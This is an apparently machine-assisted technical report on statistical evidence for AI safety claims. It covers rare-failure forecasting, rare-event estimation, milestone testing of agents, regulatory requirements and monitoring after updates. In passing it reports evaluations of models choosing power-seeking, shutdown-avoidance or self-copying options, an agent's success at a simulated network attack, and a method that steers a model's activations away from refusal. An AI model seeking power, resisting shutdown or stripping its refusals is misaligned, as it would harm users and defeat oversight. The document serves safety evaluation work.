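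The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

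Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. A developer who forecast one failure in 100,000 conversations could easily see one in 5,000.

Most of these tests replaced the real failure probability with the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could calculate in a single pass through the model. Measuring the probability of any useful dangerous answer would have taken many answers per prompt. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they took 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the highest probabilities were much larger than in the other tests, which leaves less room for error on this scale. The forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

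They also gave a model up to 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a product, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed that probability above one half, the average error was 14 points. A choice between two written options may not predict what an agent does when it can act freely.

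In these tests, the deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets, and their prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the trend may not stay linear over that range. If 1 prompt in 100,000 belongs to a type that always makes the model fail, an evaluation set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing one, and a line fitted to the other prompts would not reveal that type. Attackers who adapt to the model also change the distribution of prompts.

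The forecast has no confidence level, so it can't replace the upper bound in a safety claim, but it can show a developer which behaviours to investigate first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that its failures are easier to forecast. The method randomly splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates use. It then trains the agent so that the forecast is more accurate on the large set. An agent with predictable risks may still be too dangerous to release.

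### Estimating very small probabilities

A forecast requires the failure probability of each prompt, which takes many answers to measure by plain sampling. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no failures. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with refusing requests. They then collect this version's answers and weight the harmful ones to correct for the change.

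They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They compared it with 10,000 plain answers per prompt, which would contain one failure on average at that probability. Even at 1 in 1,000, the plain-sampling estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. 10,000 plain answers are too few to check their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss types of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces.

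Angell and colleagues also tested whether such estimates predict the risk of unseen prompts. They divided their 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to predict the highest failure probabilities in the rest. The predictions were close, but most of the original requests must have had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

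In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study a simpler event, in which a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next token. They use very small models, with one to four layers, so they can compare their estimates with results from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The probabilities range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Even these reference results are imprecise at the low end, because an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the relative standard error is about 48%.

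One method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the cases reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for nine levels, the probability of reaching the last is 1 in a billion. After each level, the method makes varied copies of the cases that reached it. It works on the model's internal activity rather than on text. Its estimates depend on a fitted model of normal internal activity, and some of the cases it creates may not correspond to any real input.

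A faster method by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton splits each recorded internal state into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns n recorded states into n² artificial ones, but the method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate the probability as zero.

Which estimator is best depends on the cost of each type of error. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q with

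∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised. The penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about the same as for one ten times too high when α = 1.5, but nearly five times as large when α = 2. The chain method did best or tied for best at 1.5, but Wu and Hilton's method did better at 2 because its errors are mostly overestimates. Overestimating is safer for a developer who must avoid approving a dangerous model, but neither method gives a bound with a stated confidence level.

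| Work | What it estimates | What it needs | Accuracy in its tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest failure probability among many new prompts | 100 to 1,000 prompts with measured failure probabilities | Average error of a factor of 50 for fixed dangerous sentences |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one prompt | About 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt and the model's weights | Close to plain sampling, but hard to check below 1 in 1,000 |
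| Parulekar and Liu | Chance that a random input produces a given token | Many calculations in sequence for each token | Less bias but more scatter than the faster method |

Two other methods concentrate on rare outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly alters whole texts to find unusual ones and estimate how often they would occur. Its experiments measured the readability of simple stories, not harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) works with unfinished answers and samples more from those that seem likely, judging by the model's internal activity, to end in failure. This method doesn't require an unsafe version of the model, and the paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

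All these methods reduce the number of answers needed, but not the number of prompts. Even if we know the failure probability precisely for each of 300 prompts, we can learn little from them about a dangerous type of prompt that is missing from the 300.

### Ten attempts by an agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or browsing websites. One attempt can take hours, so testers often run only a few. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10.

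These counts don't establish that the newer version is better at such attacks. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second. Their overlap alone doesn't settle the question, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the testers would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

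Ten attempts on one simulated network are also like ten answers to one prompt. The intervals cover only the success rate on that network, and another network might be much easier or harder.

The counts are still strong evidence that the attack is possible. Even at a 7% success rate, the lower end of the first interval, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in ten trials would have ruled out only success rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

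### Testing a long task in stages

When an agent never completes a dangerous task, testers can divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in 2024. For one task with four milestones, they ran the agent ten times from the start of each milestone. Two early Gemini models failed all 40 runs without human guidance.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a record supports when an agent can keep trying. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt, so a full run through the task takes at least four attempts. The result depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

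They work at 97.5% confidence, so they consider every set of success probabilities under which 40 failures in a row would occur at least 2.5% of the time. If the agent has the same probability p at each milestone, the highest possible p solves

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025

which gives 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can start at B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It counts some starting places that can't occur, and a computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

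If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. With a success probability of 8.8% at each milestone, the chance of this is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same 40 failures support a claim of at most 1% completion risk only up to 10 attempts. In 185 attempts, the agent would almost certainly finish.

In many computer tasks, an agent can keep at least some of its progress. For example, it can save a working program or a stolen password and resume from there after a mistake. Some tasks have checkpoints, so a failure erases only the work since the last checkpoint. The permitted number of attempts in these tasks lies between the two extremes.

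For large numbers of attempts, the difference in the amount of testing is enormous. With k milestones, a completion risk of at most ε and an error probability of α, the approximate number of failed test attempts required is

- ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k) if failures erase all progress
- ln(1/α) × B / (k! × ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress

For four milestones, a million attempts in use and a risk of 1 in 10,000, the first formula gives about 1,200 test attempts and the second about 17 million. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues get similar numbers with their exact method.

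The calculation assumes that, whatever has happened before, an agent in use is no more likely to succeed from a given point than an agent started there in a test. The tests don't check this. An agent that reached the third milestone on its own may have learned something useful that an agent placed there lacks. It may also improve with practice, skip a milestone or find another route. Axel Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can be lower than agents' actual success rates on whole tasks.

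The risk would be much higher if successes at the milestones shared a cause. Suppose the agent passes every milestone if it chooses a good strategy at the start and none otherwise, and that it chooses a good one 8.8% of the time. If it chooses anew for each test attempt, its success rate at each milestone is still 8.8%. But its chance of completing the task in four attempts is 8.8% instead of 1 in 16,600. So without an assumption about how success at one milestone depends on success at the others, 40 failures at separate milestones support no stronger claim than 40 failures at the whole task.

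Testers could check the assumption by letting the agent work from the beginning, saving the situations it reaches, and comparing its success from those situations with its success from the prepared ones. This check is hardest when the test record is clean, because an agent that never passes the first milestone never reaches the later ones by itself.

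## What regulators ask for and what a model update does to the evidence

A developer who has calculated how many examples a claim needs must still convince a regulator or an independent assessor. None of the main official texts on AI in cars, aircraft and medical devices sets that number, so developers have to choose it and justify their choice.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the data requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that screens job applicants. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires "an assessment of the availability, quantity and suitability" of the datasets a developer needs. Training, validation and test sets must be "sufficiently representative" and have "the appropriate statistical properties". A recital of the Act, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends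 the quality criteria to the labels. Article 10 does not specify a number of examples, a failure rate or a confidence level.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it falls under the rules, including Article 10, only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which can happen through an update. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

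The EU regulates a stop-sign detector in a car and a braking system in an aircraft under separate vehicle and aviation laws, so Article 10 of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds detailed rules on AI to those laws.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on datasets, prEN 18284. It will define ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page by the German standards institute DIN. DIN still listed the standard as a project in August 2026.

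*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft that covers labelling, dataset maintenance and the "semantic independence of testing data". The last of these presumably means that test examples must differ from training examples in content, so a slightly shifted copy of a training image would not count. A related international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), is less specific and excludes detailed methods and metrics from its scope.

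CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a standard can skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with any comments in the next edition, so the first edition may have known gaps.

### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the AI Act's requirements. It published them on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

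In its earlier concept paper, published as guidance in 2024, EASA asks applicants to specify how complete and representative their data must be, and to put numerical bounds on how well a model generalises to new inputs. EASA's MLEAP project found such bounds inconclusive for deep networks, so an applicant with a large vision model will have to rely mainly on tests.

The US FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report the uncertainty of their results and check performance in relevant groups of patients. It sets no general minimum number of patients.

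Two international documents cover road vehicles, and neither sets a single number of labelled examples for all systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misses a sign against a low sun. Engineers choose an acceptance criterion and derive a validation target from it, which can be a distance to drive. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in particular. Under it, engineers derive requirements for their datasets from the safety requirements.

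Some regulators set limits on failure rates, as aviation rules have long done. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles includes an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this limit from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

### What a developer must argue under AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues say a developer should first argue that its data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and record the reasons in a justification report. The developer should then show that the data meet those requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They acknowledge that data alone can't guarantee a safe model, so they also want the developer to argue that the test data are sufficient to verify each safety requirement in the operating environment.

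One example in AMLAS is a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign. Combining these with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations. The developer looks for combinations without any images and explains why the gaps are acceptable. But to claim with 95% confidence for each combination that the classifier misses at most 1 sign in 1,000, the developer would need about 50 million images. An argument that follows AMLAS should therefore include a calculation of the test size, although AMLAS has no formula for it.

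To make labels accurate, Hawkins and colleagues suggest having at least three people agree on each label, or asking experts to check a sample. How the experts reach agreement can also change a model's measured errors. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the labels first came from a majority vote of three specialists. When the same specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead, the same model's measured errors fell by 30%.

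### Should the law fix a number?

Liza argues in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that regulators have no principled way to enforce the Act's duty to assess data quantity. No theory can predict how much data a neural network needs for a real task, and developers rely on rules of thumb that guarantee nothing. Anyone can therefore claim to have the right amount, and an inspector has no principled way to check. Liza also objects that the Act doesn't specify how well a model must perform on new data.

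Liza analysed the 2021 draft, which required a "prior assessment" of the quantity of data needed and required the data to be "free of errors and complete". The final text requires only "an assessment", so a developer can revise its estimate of the quantity as it trains on more data and measures a learning curve. The final text also requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible".

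The objection is largely right about training data, but not about test data. Once a developer has stated a target failure rate and a confidence level, an inspector can calculate the smallest test that could support the claim. For example, 500 tests without a failure are not enough by themselves to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance, so the inspector should have a figure to start from.

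A fixed number of labelled examples would be easy to check, and small companies would know the cost in advance. But no single number suits every target rate, and a company could meet the requirement with images all collected during a single drive.

A developer who calculates the number of examples case by case may choose an easy target to keep the test small. Regulators could prevent this by setting the target rate and confidence level for each kind of hazard and requiring developers to calculate the number of examples from them. This seems better than either fixing the number of examples or letting developers choose the targets themselves.

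### When old test results still count

A test result applies to one version of a model in one operating distribution. Retraining can change millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those changes which signs the detector will now miss. A new version may be better on average and still miss signs that the old one found. The failure rate can also change without an update, for example if the manufacturer starts selling the car in a snowier country.

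Old results remain valid if an update, such as a dashboard redesign, leaves the model and its inputs unchanged. Some may also remain valid if the update affects only some of the situations the model handles. If a car uses separate models for day and night and the developer retrains only the night model, the daytime results still hold, as long as the car switches between the models as before. Converting a model to run on a cheaper chip needs new evidence, because rounding can change its outputs.

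Old results can also help to limit the new version's failure rate. The new version can fail only where the old one failed too, or where the old one succeeded, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of newly introduced failures

Suppose the old detector found all the signs in a random test of 5,000 images. At 97.5% confidence, it misses at most 0.74 signs in 1,000. The team then runs both versions on 15,000 fresh images of known sign locations, and the new version finds every sign that the old one finds. At 97.5% confidence, the rate of new misses is at most 0.25 in 1,000. The two limits add up to 0.99 in 1,000, so the team can claim at 95% confidence that the new version misses at most 1 sign in 1,000. People only have to check the images on which the versions disagree. The method works even if developers have since trained on the 5,000 old images, because the old result still describes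 the old version. The operating distribution must be the same in both tests, and the 15,000 images must be new to both versions.

### Comparing two versions on the same examples

A team can efficiently find out which version is better by running both on the same labelled examples, such as 10,000 random images of stop signs.

| | New version finds the sign | New version misses the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
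| Old version finds the sign | 9,984 | 2 |
| Old version misses the sign | 10 | 4 |

The old version missed 14 signs and the new one missed six. Only the 12 images on which the results differ show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

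2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 3.9%

This is fairly strong evidence that the new version is better. If the team had tested each version on a different set of 10,000 images and found 14 and 6 misses, the corresponding probability would be about 12%. Using the same images removes the chance that one version had an easier set.

With six misses in 10,000 images, the 95% upper bound on the new version's miss rate is about 1.2 in 1,000, so the comparison does not establish that it meets its stop-sign target. The two new misses also need investigation, since the detector might now have trouble with a particular kind of sign.

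If developers trained the new version on the 14 images that the old one missed, its success on ten of them is weak evidence of improvement, because it may have memorised them. The two new misses still show that the update broke something. An old test set can therefore reveal new faults in the conditions it covers, even after it can no longer support an estimate of the failure rate.

Language models need an extra check because their answers can change without an update. A tester can run the old version twice on the same prompts to see how often its results differ by chance.

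Small losses can add up if a team compares each version only with the previous one. An update that adds 0.1 misses per 1,000 signs causes one extra miss in 10,000 images, which the team would hardly notice. Twelve such updates would raise the miss rate from 0.5 to 1.7 in 1,000. It is safer to compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test.

Frequent updates also require a lot of test data. A manufacturer that releases an update every month and tests each one on 2,995 new images needs about 36,000 images a year. Each test is also another chance for a bad version to pass by luck.

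In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Neither arrangement makes test results from the old model valid for the updated one.

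### Monitoring after release

Some monitoring needs no labels. Hawkins and colleagues want a system in use to check the assumptions behind its safety argument. If the argument for a pedestrian detector assumes daylight, for example, the car can measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets dark. A developer can also compare incoming images with the test images. This can show that the car now encounters more snow, but not whether the detector fails more often.

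Measuring the failure rate takes labelled cases, often more than the original test did. Suppose a detector normally misses 1 sign in 1,000, and the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of noticing within a month if that rate doubles, with a false alarm in at most 5% of normal months. It then needs about 9,100 independent labelled cases a month, three times as many as the smallest stop-sign test. It should raise an alarm at 15 or more misses, a threshold between the nine or so expected in a normal month and the 18 expected if the rate has doubled.

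| Normal failure rate | Cases a month, false alarms in at most 5% of months | Cases a month, false alarms in at most 1% of months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 910 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,100 | 14,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91,000 | 140,000 |
| Misses that trigger the alarm | 15 | 24 |

With only 1,000 labelled cases a month, the manufacturer would need about nine months to collect as much evidence. It can react somewhat faster by keeping a running score that carries over from month to month. Each miss adds 0.69 to the score, each sign found subtracts 0.001, and the score never falls below zero. With the alarm set at 4, this method detects a doubling of the miss rate after roughly 8,000 signs on average and gives a false alarm about once in 200,000 signs. The monthly test has a similar false-alarm rate but needs about 11,000 signs on average to detect the doubling.

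The labelled cases should be a random sample of real demands. Complaints and accident reports include only the failures that somebody noticed, and their number may rise just because more people are driving the car. The car can't log a sign it never detected, so the manufacturer has to find missed signs another way, such as by checking recordings from known sign locations.

### A record for one claim

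A developer should record the claim and its evidence in enough detail for an assessor to repeat the calculation. The record below is for an imaginary detector. Before the test, the team decided to count 4,800 approaches (the minimum was 4,742) and to allow one miss.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Stop-sign detector, version 4.2, with its camera and image-processing software |
| Failure | The detector has neither reported the sign nor warned that it may be wrong by the time the car must start braking |
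| Demand | One approach to a stop sign |
| Operating distribution | Approaches by customers' cars on public roads in Germany, sampled at random over a full year |
| Target rate | At most 1 failure in 1,000 approaches |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Raw count | 5,120 approaches, with 12 images each (61,440 images) |
| Exclusions | 120 approaches in private car parks, removed before the detector ran; none removed for poor image quality |
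| Effective count | 4,800; where a drive contained several approaches, the team picked one at random before the test, which removed another 200 |
| Label checks | Sign locations came from a survey map; two people confirmed each sign and a third settled disagreements; three people rechecked the apparent failure without seeing the detector's answer |
| Earlier use of the test set | None; the developers had no access to it |
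| Result | 1 failure; upper bound 0.99 in 1,000; claim supported |
| Not covered | Signs missing from the map, other countries, new sign designs |
| Conditions for retesting | Any change to the model, camera or image processing; sale in another country; a new sign design; 15 or more failures among 9,100 randomly sampled approaches in a month |
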